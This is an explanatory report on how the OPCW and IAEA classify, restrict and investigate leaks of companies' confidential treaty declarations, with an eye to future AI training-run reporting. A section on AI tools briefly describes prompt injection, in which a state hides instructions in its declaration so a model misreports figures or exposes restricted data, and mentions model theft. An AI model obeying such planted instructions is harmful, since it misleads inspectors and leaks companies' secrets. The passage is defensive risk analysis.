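# How the OPCW and the IAEA protect companies' secrets, and what training-run reports would need

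## What states declare to the OPCW and the IAEA, and why companies worry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states without nuclear weapons keep the promise they made in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to turn civil nuclear material into bombs. Both bodies need data about what industrial plants make, how much, where and for what purpose. Companies must hand over this data, even though they regard much of it as trade secrets.

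More than sixty years of nuclear inspections and almost thirty of chemical ones offer evidence on whether an international body can learn enough to verify a treaty without giving away what it learns. Proposals for an international AI agency often use the IAEA as a model. Such an agency would need reports on large training runs, the computations in which developers set an AI model's parameters from data. Those reports would describe work that developers hide from one another, so a leak could help a rival company or a rival state.

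### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now binds 193 states (called States Parties). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. For the first 25 years, the OPCW's Secretariat, its permanent staff including the inspectors, spent much of its effort watching states destroy their old arsenals. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The remaining work is largely to make sure that nobody builds chemical weapons again, which requires monitoring ordinary chemical plants.

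Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into inks, pesticides and plastics. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other poisons with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but are not made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers bulk chemicals such as phosgene. A further category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, since their equipment might also be able to make weapons.

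The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 states in 2024. Only 457 handled Schedule 2 chemicals and 400 Schedule 3, so the worry about trade secrets is concentrated in several hundred sites. Another 4,617 made unlisted chemicals, for which a state files a description once and updates it each year. Inspectors made 200 industry visits in 2024, equal to about 4% of the 5,072 facilities open to inspection, so verification relies mostly on the declarations.

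The IAEA's Statute, or founding charter, entered into force on 29 July 1957. The NPT, the treaty that gives the IAEA most of its inspection work, followed on 5 March 1970. Article III of the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and analysis the IAEA uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use.

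The five parties that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty. West German and Japanese officials complained during the negotiations that inspectors would walk through their countries' reactors and laboratories but not those of their American and British competitors. The United States and Britain later voluntarily opened civil plants to the IAEA.

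### From a chemical plant to The Hague

Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is also a precursor of mustard gas, is listed in Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a British factory makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it in a year, the operator has to report. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain that the operator receives a legal notice and fills in an electronic form, and that it is an offence to fail to return the form without reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false answers. Above ten tonnes, the site can also be inspected.

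The form goes to the UK National Authority. Every State Party must set up such an office to carry out the Convention at home and deal with the OPCW, and Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Its officials collect returns from about 350 organisations a year, combine them into the national declaration, and send that to The Hague through the OPCW's online Secure Information Exchange. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the figures for 2024 were sent on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before the deadline.

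Other states take longer to file. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states with something to declare that met the 31 March 2026 deadline. For the previous year, 69 filed on time and another 21 filed late.

Part VII of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out what a state must declare about a Schedule 2 site:

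- the names of the site, the plant and the owner, with the address and the building number;
- the chemical's name, trade name and structural formula;
- the plant's production capacity for that chemical, and whether the plant makes other things as well;
- the amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, and a forecast of production and use for the next;
- the purpose, including the types of product, the kind of buyer at home and the countries of export.

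Each state also declares national totals for every Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports split by country. Nine British organisations filed Schedule 2 declarations in 2025, spread over several chemicals, so the national total for one chemical may be close to a single company's output and do little to conceal it.

British officials also collect more than the treaty requires in Part VII. They want the names of the UK firms that supplied the chemical and those that bought it, so that they can find other companies with a duty to report. The company's domestic customer list therefore goes into a government database.

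Capacity is probably the figure a rival would most like to know. Suppose the thiodiglycol factory can make 1,000 tonnes a year and made 960 last year. A competitor who knew both numbers would know the factory couldn't take on another large customer, and could raise its price to that customer with little fear of being underbid. If the factory had made only 400 tonnes, the competitor would expect a price war and might put off building a new plant.

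The OPCW needs the tonnages to compare what one state says it exported with what another says it imported. It found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were above the declaration threshold in 2023. Most of these may well be clerical, but nobody could look for the others without the tonnages.

### From a nuclear plant to Vienna

Two model texts set the rules for what states declare to the IAEA, starting with records of their nuclear material. The model safeguards agreement of 1972 was written for states that join the NPT. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is a supplement that each state decides separately whether to accept.

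When a cylinder of enriched uranium arrives at a plant that makes reactor fuel, the operator weighs it, determines its share of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and records the quantity in the plant's ledger. The operator sends the entry to the state authority, the office that keeps the national accounts of nuclear material. Under the model agreement, the state reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. IAEA staff compare that report with the one from the sender's side, and inspectors later weigh and measure material at the plant to check whether the records are accurate.

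Some states handle this middle stage jointly with their neighbours. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, is a party to its members' safeguards agreement, and Brazil and Argentina run a joint accounting agency under a 1991 agreement.

Besides the accounts, the state files design information, which covers the plant's capacity and layout, the path nuclear material takes through it, and the arrangement of the equipment that handles the material. A state that has accepted the Additional Protocol also declares activities that need not involve nuclear material, such as research on enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, along with its plans for the next ten years.

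Nuclear declarations require more engineering detail than chemical ones. British chemical companies must state their tonnages, but the UK government tells them they need not declare the exact nature of steps such as purification. A nuclear plant's operator must explain how material moves through the building.

A competitor could use an enrichment plant's declarations to estimate how well its centrifuges perform. These plants raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Suppose a plant's accounts for one year show 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5%, made from natural uranium, with 0.25% of uranium-235 left in the waste. A textbook formula gives about 687,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If the design information shows 15,000 centrifuges running all year, each one delivers about 46 units a year. Enrichment companies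 guard that number closely because a competitor could use it to judge the machine and make a first estimate of production costs. It would also be useful to a government that wanted a bomb.

### Four ways a secret can escape

A company's data can get out through a member of staff, a government that receives it, an intruder, or what an inspector sees on site. It helps to consider these risks separately, because a defence against one may be useless against another, as a secrecy agreement is against a burglar or encryption is against a foreign ministry that receives the data lawfully.

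Staff are the obvious risk, since they serve for a limited time and then look for other jobs, some of them in industry. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, known as the Confidentiality Annex, requires each employee to sign an individual secrecy agreement that covers the period of employment and the five years after it. The annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date. Within the Secretariat, access is on a need-to-know basis, determined by a person's task rather than rank.

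Other governments are a less obvious risk to companies, because the chemical treaty entitles them to some of the data. States want to judge for themselves whether others comply, so the Secretariat must send any State Party that asks a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their owners, addresses and main activities, and the names and formulas of the declared chemicals. The Verification Annex does not include capacity, current tonnages or purposes in that list. However, the Confidentiality Annex counts states' annual declarations among the data that the Secretariat must routinely give members "in accordance with" the Verification Annex, which leaves some argument about how much a government may see. A government must protect what it receives at the level of confidentiality set for it, but it has an obvious temptation to misuse the data if a company it backs competes with the declared plant.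 The risk is smaller at the IAEA, because the model safeguards agreement forbids the agency to pass such information to other states, with narrow exceptions.

An intruder's chances depend on how many copies of the data exist and how they are sent. The thiodiglycol figure is in the company's own files, the National Authority's database and the OPCW's systems. By the end of 2024, the secure channel, called the Secure Information Exchange, had active users from 66 states, while 102 states filed declarations on past activities that year, so at least 36 must have sent theirs some other way. As one remedy, the Confidentiality Annex sensibly allows photographs and plans that inspectors need at only one facility to stay locked up there.

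Inspectors also see things that nobody has declared. At a Schedule 2 site, they may stay for up to 96 hours and look at storage areas, feed lines, valves, flow meters, control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels. They can ask questions, examine records and request photographs, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual that India's National Authority wrote for its escort officers. A good process chemist could work out a fair amount from the order of the equipment alone. To protect such information, the treaty allows managed access, which lets a site hide sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. Inspectors may not record what they come across by accident if it has nothing to do with compliance, though they may still remember it.

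### Why a company depends on its government

These treaties are between states, and states hold the rights under them. Under the Confidentiality Annex, information is confidential if the State Party it came from says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention. That test does not include damage to a company, although the criteria for the more detailed classification levels do include commercial harm.

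One of the eight states that declared stockpiles of chemical weapons used this right to ask that its name stay secret, and the OPCW still refers to it only as "a State Party". A company cannot make such a request itself.

Companies also have less power than states to bring complaints. The Director-General must open an investigation if a State Party alleges a breach, or if there seem to be sufficient signs of one. A company can write to the Director-General and try to persuade him or her to investigate, but its allegation does not compel an investigation. Cases that involve both a State Party and the OPCW go to the Confidentiality Commission, a 20-member body that settles such disputes, where the state rather than the company is the party.

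So a firm that suspects a leak has to convince its own government first. Officials will weigh the firm's loss against the trouble of accusing an international body, or another government, when most of the evidence is in The Hague. A large chemical company may get a hearing easily, but a small one, or the local subsidiary of a foreign group, can be less sure of one.

Companies depend on their government well before any leak. During an inspection, government escorts accompany the team, and India's National Authority lists protecting the facility's confidential information among the escorts' key functions. Afterwards the state, not the company, receives the final report for comment. The Confidentiality Annex requires only the state's agreement for the OPCW to release information, although Britain's National Authority asks the company before agreeing.

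Nuclear operators are in the same position. The parties to a safeguards agreement are the state and the IAEA, with Euratom as a third in the European Union. An operator who believes its plant design has leaked must ask its government to take up the matter.

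## How the OPCW classifies and restricts confidential information

The OPCW's confidentiality rules start by limiting what it may ask for, because data it never collects cannot leak from it. Under its Confidentiality Annex, it may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job efficiently and on time, and it must specify as precisely as possible what a state has to hand over. Its classification levels and access rules apply to the information it collects.

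### Ranges instead of exact tonnages

The limit most helps companies that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which are produced in bulk. Part VIII of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a state report a site's yearly production of such a chemical as one of five ranges. These are 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

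A plant that made 960 tonnes of phosgene therefore has the same entry on the form as one that made 250 tonnes. The state doesn't have to declare the plant's capacity either, so a competitor who stole the form could not tell whether the plant had enough spare capacity to supply another large customer.

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the state must give both exact amounts and the capacity. The difference from Schedule 3 seems to follow from what inspectors check. According to Part VII on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors at a Schedule 2 site verify that levels of production, processing and consumption are consistent with the declaration, and a tenfold range would make that check nearly worthless. At a Schedule 3 site, their particular aim is to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical, for which the exact output hardly matters. The Secretariat does need to know whether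 the site made more than 200 tonnes, because only then is it open to inspection, and the lowest range ends at 200 tonnes.

Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, by far the largest group, also report in ranges. The codes for these ranges are in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), which national officials use to fill in the forms.

However, the ranges do not always hide how much a plant produces. States declare their national totals for each Schedule 3 chemical as quantities rather than ranges, so if a country has only one phosgene plant, the national production total reveals that plant's production.

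### Three levels, defined by harm

The detailed rules are in the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, which member states adopted in 1997 (current text in OPCW 2017). The treaty's test for the Director-General leaves out damage to a company. The Policy partly makes up for this weakness by requiring the Director-General to consider the damage that disclosure could do to a firm and the advantage it could give to others, such as a rival. The Director-General must weigh these against the needs of verification and the benefits of publishing general information about how the Convention is working.

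Once information counts as confidential, it gets one of three levels.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Some of the Policy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Would be prejudicial to the Convention, or to the interests of a state, a company or a citizen | Declarations that the state considers to be at this level; general reports on verification results; routine confidential letters |
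| OPCW PROTECTED | May cause substantial damage to any of these | Declarations that the state considers to be at this level; unpublished technical information about processes and products; general information about sales and costs; inspection reports |
| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Would cause serious damage, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy | Declarations that the state considers to be at this level; samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; detailed customer lists with the quantities sold |

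The Policy's definitions set no monetary threshold for "substantial" or "serious" damage, so officials have to judge how severe the damage would be. On a literal reading, they also have to judge how likely it is, because PROTECTED covers information whose disclosure *may* cause substantial damage, while HIGHLY PROTECTED covers information whose disclosure *would* cause serious damage.

Annual declarations, the documents that matter most to chemical companies, appear among the examples at all three classification levels. They therefore have no default level, and two governments could assign different levels to the same kind of figure from two competing plants.

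Documents often mix levels, and the most sensitive item sets the level of the whole document. The author can mark individual paragraphs with their own levels or put all the confidential material in an annex. Neither step lowers the level of the whole document, but paragraph markings make it easier to pass on the less sensitive parts later. According to the OPCW's handbook, the Secretariat's standard practice is to strictly control even "unclassified" information from member states, and nobody may publish it without the consent of the state that sent it.

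### Who decides, and for how long

The state that supplies confidential information chooses its classification level. If a state sends unmarked information that appears confidential, the Director-General sets a provisional level and must promptly consult the state. Inspectors who find unmarked sensitive information at a site must treat it as HIGHLY PROTECTED until the state tells them otherwise.

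When the Secretariat writes a document itself, its author proposes a classification level and the Director-General makes the final decision. This doesn't let the Secretariat bypass the state's choice, because a report that draws on a PROTECTED declaration must, as a rule, be at least PROTECTED too. Under the OPCW's Policy, the report must be classified higher if the facts in it are more sensitive together than separately.

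The supplying state also controls later changes to an item's classification. Governments that receive the item, and Secretariat officials at branch head rank or above, can ask for a different level if they have a clear operational need, but the change requires the supplying state's written consent. If the supplying state wants a change, the Secretariat must make it, although the Director-General may discuss the consequences first.

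States have considerable power over how the OPCW classifies the information they provide, because the Confidentiality Annex requires a classification system that protects their rights. There is probably a practical reason as well. The OPCW depends on governments to collect the data, and a government that feared its information would later be given a lower classification would be tempted to file as little as it could. However, a state may not use a confidentiality marking to conceal a violation, or to stop the Secretariat from passing on data that the Convention entitles other states to receive.

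This arrangement serves governments better than companies. The official who marks the form may know little about the company's market, and the Policy gives the company no right to a particular classification level. A government could carelessly mark everything RESTRICTED. It could also mark everything HIGHLY PROTECTED out of caution, which would slow the Secretariat's work and make it harder for staff to see which files need the most care.

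The supplying state can also set an end date for the classification. If it doesn't, the classification lasts indefinitely. The Policy doesn't explicitly explain this default, but it fits the rule on consent. If protection lapsed because a state hadn't set an end date, the OPCW would in effect be declassifying the state's data without written permission.

Still, the default is hard to reconcile with the Annex, which calls for the "justified durability" of confidentiality. The 1998 output of a plant that closed in 2005 has the same protection as last year's figure from a working plant, though few competitors would pay for the older figure. This doesn't hurt companies, but the Secretariat has to guard an ever larger archive, and researchers have a harder time studying how verification has worked. The Director-General can ask states from time to time to agree to declassify old records, but publishing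 those records requires a separate decision.

### How a declaration moves through the Secretariat

States send confidential declarations to the OPCW in The Hague through the Secure Information Exchange or have an official representative deliver them by hand. According to the OPCW's handbook, a representative delivering a declaration makes an appointment with the Declarations Branch, shows an OPCW identity card, hands over the papers inside the headquarters building, and receives a signed note of receipt. When a representative collects a confidential document, two members of the branch must be present. The Secretariat asks states not to use email, post, couriers or fax, and warns that it can't guarantee that documents sent that way won't be read before they arrive.

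Within the OPCW, the need-to-know rule starts from a written description of each post, which specifies the confidential information its holder needs. Permission to access PROTECTED or HIGHLY PROTECTED information must refer to the person's particular functions. Permission for HIGHLY PROTECTED information must also be in writing and cover the individual case. The Director-General settles any doubts about who needs to know what.

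The Secretariat must give a state at least 30 days' notice before a staff member receives access to confidential data about that state. For inspectors, the notice that proposes them as inspectors is enough. If the Secretariat wanted to give British declarations to an analyst who used to work for a foreign competitor of a British chemical company, the British government would have at least 30 days to raise concerns. But the notice rule doesn't give the government a veto, and the company would learn about the analyst only if the government told it.

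Once an analyst has access, the Secretariat must record each item the analyst opens, with the date and time. Staff log on to the computer system individually so that nobody can read a file under a colleague's name. Copying HIGHLY PROTECTED papers normally requires the registered consent of a senior official other than the person making the copy, and each copy gets a number. The Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises these procedures, and a separate office audits them.

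Such records can shorten the list of suspects after a leak, which may deter someone worried about their career and possible penalties. They help less when many people had good reason to open the file, and they do little to stop an authorised reader from remembering a number.

The Secretariat must also store data in a form that hides which facility it belongs to, as far as effective verification allows. It uses codes in place of facility names, so somebody who finds a stray page should not see the name of the factory. Other details on the page can still identify the plant. Few sites handle Schedule 2 chemicals, and a given chemical may have only one producer in a country. In that case, a page that gave the country, the chemical and the tonnage would identify the plant to anyone in the trade, so codes protect less against competitors than against outsiders.

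The OPCW's Policy distinguishes dissemination, which means passing data to authorised staff and member governments, from release, which means passing it to anyone else. Confidential information about a state can be released if that state expressly agrees. Otherwise, the proposal to release it goes to the Conference, where all member states sit, or to the Executive Council, a smaller governing body, and the Director-General must still seek the state's written consent.

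A state can usually withhold that consent, but not to escape its obligations under the Convention. This exception is for serious cases, such as when the Council takes a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, and should rarely involve an ordinary company's production figures. A journalist or market analyst who asked for those figures would not get them without the government's agreement.

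### Classifying one factory's secrets

The imaginary British factory from earlier can make 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and made 960 last year. British officials have to choose a classification level for its annual tonnage, and the Policy's examples don't determine which, since a declaration can be at any level. The officials would have to consider the damage if a rival learned that the factory was running near capacity.

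That could cost the company a significant amount of money, but it isn't certain to, so PROTECTED seems the best fit. An official who believed everybody in the trade already knew the figure might reasonably choose RESTRICTED. HIGHLY PROTECTED would be easy to defend if the factory had only one product and one large competitor.

The process flow diagram shows the route from raw materials to finished product, and it is listed as an example of HIGHLY PROTECTED information. Part VII of the Verification Annex doesn't require the state to declare it, so the OPCW would normally see it only during an inspection. The company's best protection is to keep the diagram locked up at the factory and let the inspectors use it there. The Secretariat then never has to classify it, but the inspectors must still protect it as they would HIGHLY PROTECTED information. If a copy goes to The Hague, each reader needs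 written permission.

The declaration doesn't include the customer list either, only the kinds of buyer and the countries of export. But inspectors can ask for records to check that nobody has diverted the chemical, and sales records may contain customers' names. The inspectors would not be allowed to write the names down if they had no bearing on compliance. A detailed list with the quantities sold to each customer would be HIGHLY PROTECTED. A statement that most of the output goes to ink makers would probably be PROTECTED at most, as general information about commercial transactions.

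British officials also hold the names of the factory's domestic customers. The OPCW's classification levels apply to information that the OPCW acquires or produces, so as long as the list stays with the British government, its confidentiality depends on British rules.

The diagram and the customer list, the two most sensitive of the three items by the Policy's standards, may therefore never leave Britain. The tonnage has to be sent abroad every year, and other governments have a better argument for seeing it than for seeing the other two.

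### What other governments may see

A classification level determines how people must handle information, not which governments are entitled to it. If the British government marks its declaration HIGHLY PROTECTED, everyone who receives it must take great care with it, but the marking cannot keep the data from another member state that is entitled to it under paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex. The Policy repeats this rule for each of the three levels.

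States want to judge one another's compliance for themselves, so the OPCW's Policy grants each State Party an "unquestionable need to know" where the data serves that purpose. A government has this need because it is a member, and it doesn't have to show, as a staff member does, that a task requires the information.

When a state requests data that falls under paragraph 2(b), the Secretariat copies and sends it as a matter of routine. When a state wants other confidential data for a particular purpose, such as settling a dispute, the Director-General or a delegate must confirm that the requesting state needs the data, and the state that the data came from or concerns must agree.

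How much the Secretariat passes on to governments therefore depends on how paragraph 2(b) is read. The paragraph lists states' initial and annual declarations, "in accordance with the provisions set forth in the Verification Annex". These words could mean that the Secretariat passes on only what the Verification Annex requires it to pass on. They could also describe the declarations that states file, in which case any government that asks receives the whole form.

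A good argument for the narrow reading is that Parts VII and VIII of the Verification Annex list, item by item, what other states may have on request. Those lists would have little point if the states received everything anyway. Defenders of the wide reading can reply that paragraph 2(b) has a separate entry for information that the Convention requires the OPCW to supply to all states, which would be partly redundant if the entry on declarations covered only the listed items. The narrow reading seems more natural, but a company can't be sure that every government shares it.

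On the narrow reading, other governments can learn a Schedule 3 site's name, owner, address and main activities, and the names of its chemicals, but not even the broad range its production falls in. For a Schedule 2 site, they also learn whether it produces, processes or consumes the chemical. If a plant made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons at any time since 1946, they also learn its production capacity and the dates and quantities of the weapons work.

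This would do the thiodiglycol factory little harm, because a company that sells a chemical usually advertises it. A company that buys thiodiglycol as an ingredient has more to fear. If it has found a cheaper way to make a dye, a competitor's chemists could work out where to start looking for the method once they learn that it consumes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year. Giving tonnages as ranges or leaving them out doesn't help such a company, because the secret is which chemical it uses.

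On the wide reading, any of the other 192 member states could receive information on the factory's capacity, its 960 tonnes, its forecast for next year and its export markets.

The Convention requires a government that receives such data to use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty, so passing it to a state-owned company would be a breach. The government must normally protect the data at least as well as it protects its own information of comparable sensitivity. The Director-General can ask how it does so, but under the OPCW's Policy, it may be enough for the government to confirm that it meets the standard.

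This is much weaker than the protection inside the Secretariat. Britain does not get 30 days' notice before an official in another capital opens the file, and the OPCW's record of who has read it ends with the diplomat who collected it. If the tonnage later appeared in a competitor's business plan, it would be hard to show which government it came from, or that it came from a government at all. This is the largest gap in the system for a company whose main rival is backed by a powerful state, and a higher classification would not close it.

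### AI tools and confidential declarations

The OPCW may soon use AI to help handle declarations. A working group of its Scientific Advisory Board studied the idea during 2025 and made its recommendations in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that file declarations use non-standard formats, some of them printed or handwritten. Staff have to type these non-standard declarations into the system. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and the archives also contain a large amount of unscanned paper.

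The group therefore recommends a system that would turn old and new declarations into machine-readable text, translate them into English and put their figures into a searchable database. It could help staff find cases where one state's declared exports don't match another's declared imports. The group also wants a general chatbot for tasks such as summarising documents and answering inspectors' questions about equipment and chemical processes.

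Any such tool would have to comply with the Confidentiality Annex and the Policy, and the group recommends running it on a network with no outside connection. This should prevent the most obvious accident, in which a staff member pastes a company's data into a commercial chatbot whose provider keeps it. Human experts would check each extracted record against the original before approving it. The system would log who validated or opened each declaration, and the OPCW would tell member states how it uses AI. The group took much of this from the IAEA, whose safeguards department already has an in-house chatbot with no internet connection. It advises the OPCW to begin with a small trial.

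The OPCW's working group also warns of two kinds of attack, prompt injection and theft of the model. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. Declarations come from outside the Secretariat, so a hostile state could in principle hide instructions in its own declaration. A disconnected network would make it hard to send stolen data out, but the model might still misreport a figure or show staff members information they had no permission to see. If somebody stole a model that the OPCW had trained on declarations, they might be able to recover confidential data from it.

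These precautions are sensible, but a searchable archive would still make confidential information easier for a thief or a dishonest employee to find. Either could query it about every thiodiglycol producer since 1997 instead of reading through a room full of handwritten forms in six languages. The group recommends access controls based on a person's role, which may suit most declarations. HIGHLY PROTECTED ones would need more, because the Policy requires written permission for each individual case.

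The rule on combined information could be the hardest to apply. If an analyst asks an AI tool to compare ten years of a plant's declared output with its capacity, the answer may be more sensitive than any of the declarations it draws on, and somebody has to decide whether it needs a higher classification. The Policy gives that decision to a document's author. With an AI tool, that would presumably be the analyst who typed the question, who might not notice that the answer revealed a new secret.

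## What follows a breach at the OPCW: penalties, immunity and compensation

Under the OPCW's Policy, a breach of confidentiality includes any unauthorised disclosure of the organisation's information to a person, government or company, whatever the intention or the consequences. An analyst who emailed a plant's capacity to a friend in the chemical industry would commit a breach, and so would one who sent it to the wrong address by mistake. Read literally, this definition covers even unclassified material. The Secretariat now marks such material "OPCW OFFICIAL", according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024), a speech by the OPCW's Deputy Director-General.

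A violation, which requires less than a breach, is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure, even if no outsider learns anything. An inspector who leaves a laptop with inspection notes in a taxi would probably commit a violation even if the driver returned it unopened. The two terms overlap a good deal in practice, but because "violation" is wider, the OPCW can act on carelessness before it costs a company money.

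### How an investigation runs

The Director-General must investigate when there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, even if no government has alleged a breach. Under the OPCW's Policy, this means facts that somebody can state and which support a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred. The loss or suspected loss of a confidential document also starts the procedure. A government should make its allegation in writing and, if possible, describe the information, the time and place of the breach, and the damage. It can start an investigation fairly easily, since it needs to supply evidence only as far as it can.

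The Director-General then reviews whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If there isn't, the Director-General can end the investigation. If there is a case and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, but may give the Council details only if that state agrees.

The investigators can examine documents, interview staff and consult governments. They can also consult company representatives, but only if a government has nominated them. So the firm that knows most about the stolen information may need its government's help to explain it to the investigators.

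In the meantime, the Director-General can take a suspect who is still on staff off certain work, block their access to files, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. The suspect receives a registered letter that explains the decision and any way to challenge it. The Director-General can also propose immediate action to protect anyone the leak might harm, if necessary after consulting the Executive Council.

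At the end of the investigation, the Director-General writes a report that states whether there was a breach or violation. If there was a breach, the report should assess how severe it was, based on whether somebody acted deliberately, accidentally or negligently, what obligations they broke, how much damage they did or could have done, and what private advantage anyone gained.

The report has a full version and an edited one. The full version goes only to those directly involved in the investigation, including the accused staff and the government that complained. Any State Party can request the edited version, and the Director-General's annual report to the Conference includes a summary. The Policy doesn't list the harmed company as a recipient of the full version, so the company would have to persuade somebody that it was directly involved, or rely on what its government could tell it.

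If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone who will receive the full report, except the suspects. The progress report sets out the steps taken so far and the reasons for the delay. If it then becomes clear that nobody can resolve the delay quickly, the Director-General may close the investigation and ask for the Confidentiality Commission to take up the case. The Policy doesn't set a deadline for finishing an investigation.

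This procedure makes the Director-General responsible for investigating the OPCW's own staff, even though a finding that an inspector sold secrets would embarrass the organisation. The arrangement has a good reason, since an outside investigator would be one more person who saw the secrets, and the Director-General already controls the access records. The main check is that a government dissatisfied with the report can take the case to the Commission after consultations fail.

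### Penalties for current and former staff

The ban on disclosure in the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex still applies to former staff after their secrecy agreements run out. In its 2020 report on leaked documents about Douma, in Syria, the OPCW treated staff obligations as continuing after people leave.

The agreements' limit of five years after employment still matters, because the Director-General should check whether the agreement can be used in legal action against a staff member. An inspector who sold a design six years after leaving would break the treaty's ban but perhaps not the agreement, and a court may well find it easier to hold a person to a document they signed than to a treaty between states. Five years is also short for a chemical plant, which may run on much the same design for decades.

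If a serving staff member has committed a breach, the Director-General must discipline them under the OPCW's staff rules, taking into account the severity of the breach and their share of the responsibility. The staff member may be able to appeal.

Under the OPCW's Policy, former staff can face a written censure, a bar on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of financial or other entitlements, such as those from the OPCW Provident Fund. The Director-General can combine these penalties and doesn't need a recommendation from the Joint Disciplinary Committee first.

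These penalties would do little to deter an ex-inspector with a well-paid job at a competitor. The first two matter mainly to people who want to keep working in arms control. The third could hurt, but only while the OPCW still controls money or benefits that the person wants.

### Why a prosecution needs a waiver of immunity

International officials generally have immunity from national courts for what they do in their work. Without it, a government that disliked an inspection could prosecute the inspector. But immunity can also block a well-founded prosecution, so the Confidentiality Annex lets the Director-General waive it for serious breaches.

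The OPCW's Policy sets stricter conditions for waiving immunity than the annex does. The breach must be serious, the investigation must have established individual responsibility, and somebody must have suffered damage as a result. Suppose airport security catches an inspector carrying a stolen process diagram before anyone else has seen it. On a literal reading, the Director-General could dismiss the inspector but not waive immunity, because the theft hasn't caused damage yet. The Director-General might argue that the theft had already damaged confidence in the Convention, though that would be a strained reading of the rule.

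The Director-General may decide against a waiver even when the case meets all the conditions. The person accused may be able to appeal against a waiver, but the Policy provides no appeal for a government that wanted one and didn't get it. The government would have to raise the matter as part of a wider dispute.

Former staff may keep their immunity for acts during their service. If an inspector copied a diagram while employed and sold it after leaving, a prosecutor could argue that immunity did not cover the sale. The copying would be harder to prosecute without a waiver.

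Even after a waiver of immunity, a prosecutor also needs a national law that makes the disclosure an offence and a court with jurisdiction over it. Under the Policy, legal proceedings should follow if the Director-General or an affected state requests them, and states should take suitable measures to make this possible. However, each state decides whether its own law applies. If an inspector stole a design in Britain, kept it in the Netherlands and sold it in a third country, each government might think that another was better placed to prosecute. The Policy allows the Conference to consider a common arrangement for such cases.

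If the suspect lives in a state outside the Convention, such as Egypt or Israel, the Director-General may ask the Executive Council or the Conference for authority to encourage that state to act. The Convention does not oblige the state to agree.

### The Confidentiality Commission and its caseload

A government can also be responsible for a breach. If an investigation implicates a government, that government must explain how it handled the OPCW's information and take appropriate legal action, and the Director-General may ask the Executive Council to respond. A state must also name the individuals who received the data if asked. But the Policy lists penalties only for former staff, not for states, so if a government denies responsibility, the Director-General has to settle the dispute.

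The Confidentiality Commission exists for such disputes. The Conference appoints its 20 members from government nominees, four from each of five regional groups. According to the OPCW, they serve in a personal capacity for at most three consecutive two-year terms. Their fields include international law, the chemical industry and data security. They may not hold any other OPCW office or have a financial relationship with the organisation, and any member with a conflict of interest must stay out of the case.

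The Commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW, disputes between two states if both agree, and other confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague acts as its registry, under an agreement signed in 1998, to keep the administration of cases separate from the Secretariat.

Under the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022), the Commission's chair must first offer mediation, no later than 21 days after the statement of defence is served. A committee of five members, normally one from each region, can hold informal talks with the two sides. If the sides settle, the Commission certifies the result.

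If they don't, the Commission can hold fact-finding or conciliation hearings and must issue its final report within 30 days after the hearings end. The report must cover whether there was a breach, who was responsible, and the nature and amount of the damage, and it recommends a remedy. It also sets deadlines for each side to say whether it accepts the recommendations, which are not binding.

Under the OPCW's Policy, two states can agree in advance to binding arbitration by the Commission, but a government with a complaint against the OPCW itself can get only a recommendation. A damage figure from neutral experts could still help a government negotiate, because it would be harder to dismiss than a company's own estimate.

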